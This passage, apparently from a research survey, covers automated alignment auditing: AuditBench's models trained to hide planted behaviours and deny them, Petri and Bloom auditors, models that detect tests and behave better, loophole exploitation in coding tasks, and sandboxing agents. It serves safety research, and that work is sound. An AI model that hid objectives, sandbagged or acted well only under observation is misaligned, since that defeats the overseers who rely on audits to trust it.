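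A search could use the same map to keep any scenario that produced an unfamiliar kind of action. Hodoscope is a monitoring tool, so this use is a suggestion. Leaving out task details should help keep the signal from changing when only the setting changes, just as a goal signal shouldn't change when only a maze's walls do. But because Hodoscope compares groups, a behaviour that every agent shares wouldn't stand out.

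In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge a scenario's novelty by whether fixes for known failures also work on it. They turn the failures in an existing safety benchmark into short rules, then add the rules one by one to the agent's instructions. A new scenario counts as uncovered if the agent still acts unsafely with all the rules in place. Across three benchmarks, more than 20% of the scenarios they generated were uncovered.

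This avoids counting a failure as new just because the story is different. The measure isn't exact, since an agent might understand a rule that covers the case and still fail to follow it. It also takes many runs to compute, so it is better for checking a finished set of tests than for guiding each step of the search.

### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure what these searches miss by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it, much as software testers check whether their tests catch mutants. The first such "auditing games" used human auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found a hidden objective in one model. In another game, auditors couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models from their responses alone.

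Automated auditors have had mixed results. An agent that investigated a planted objective succeeded in 13% of attempts under standard settings, according to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. Another agent from the same project held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An investigating model questioned each target, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times per target for each set of tools.

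| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and signals that push the target's network towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The last tool worked best because a separate model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results at once. When the investigator had to write the texts itself, it succeeded no more often than with conversation alone. In two-thirds of those runs, the investigator never used the tool.

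With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. It also asked far fewer questions of its own and often followed up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri used its default seeds, many of which were about opportunities for serious sabotage, so the experiment tested that seed list as much as the method.

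One planted behaviour shows how much the right edit matters. The target model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, just as a tester can't expose a corner-seeking mouse without moving the cheese. When a tool made the target write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

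Investigators sometimes found the evidence but misread it. Petri's summaries directly described one model growing steadily more cheerful, but investigators took this for ordinary flattery. Such mistakes help explain why AuditBench's success rates are so much lower than Bloom's nine out of ten. Bloom was given a description of each behaviour and only had to detect it, while AuditBench's investigator had to work out what to look for. Anyone searching for a misgeneralized goal has to do the same.

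Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from examples and had been trained more strongly not to confess. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An audit that found nothing in such a model would therefore be weak evidence that nothing was hidden. Goals that emerge naturally could be even harder to find, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clearer traces in its network.

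A tester should also check how sensitive the auditor is to its instructions. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor extra material and scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the target exploited loopholes in coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase for inspiration. In another pairing, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor had transcripts of the target's earlier tests. Most of that rise also occurred when the auditor received only the abstract of the paper describing those tests. The extra material had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied.

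### Scenarios that look like tests

An ordinary program processes a file the same way whether it comes from a fuzzer or a user, but a language model may notice that a scenario looks artificial, conclude that it is being tested, and behave better than it otherwise would. A search that favours unusual scenarios could therefore hide the goal it is meant to reveal. An odd maze doesn't cause this problem with a mouse, although the mouse may fail there for lack of skill.

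Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of suspicion. Some clues are part of the task, such as giving the model unusual authority, and removing them would spoil the test. Others come from a carelessly built environment, such as inconsistent tool results or an obviously planted temptation. To reduce the second kind, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that returns implausible messages to the auditor for revision before the target sees them.

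On Claude models, the classifier and the new seeds together reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced them by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. These figures count only cases where the model said in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

For most models, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, and the transcripts suggest this was because the more realistic scenarios hid the temptation among ordinary material, where some models never noticed it. A low score can therefore mean that the model rejected the temptation, suspected a test, or missed the opportunity. A tester can check whether the model missed it by asking afterwards what it found in the files.

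Other attempts at realism have also had uneven results. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which targets exploited loopholes didn't change significantly. Slater and colleagues found that a codebase sometimes reduced loophole exploitation, the opposite of what one would expect if targets had been holding back mainly out of suspicion. They suggest that outside material might restrict the auditor's freedom to invent effective scenarios.

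Making individual messages realistic isn't enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose prompts were hard to distinguish from those of real users. When a Petri auditor used it, the audits as a whole became no more realistic.

A coverage signal for scenarios would therefore need to be paired with a plausibility test, like the one in PROBE's reward. Testers could also borrow from metamorphic testing and run pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether they contain a clue that the scenario is a test. If the agent behaves better when the clue is present, its good behaviour elsewhere in the search is less reassuring. This comparison would detect suspicion only if the clue affects it. A model that already suspects both scenarios are tests would behave the same way in each.

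### Keeping the tests contained

In Petri's original design, the auditor makes up the tools' results, so nothing happens outside the transcript if the target tries to send an email or delete a file. This makes testing safer, but as Gupta and colleagues say of Bloom, simulated tools can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a more realistic version for coding agents. It tests the model inside software that people use, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that software's real instructions and tools. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the tester's computer. But according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the auditor can no longer write the target's standing instructions or invent tools. It can edit only the conversation and other material that enters the conversation.

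Containment is essential when an agent has real tools, because with live internet access it could change real websites or send real messages. A scenario search adds to this risk because it runs the agent many times and favours situations where the agent misbehaves. If an agent takes a harmful action in one run out of 10,000, a search of 100,000 runs should produce about ten such actions, and more if the search is working well.

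A sandbox prevents this kind of harm only if it is cut off from the internet, so the tester has to provide copies of any websites or services the scenario needs. The copies must be convincing, because the agent could infer from a broken link or an empty inbox that it is in a test.
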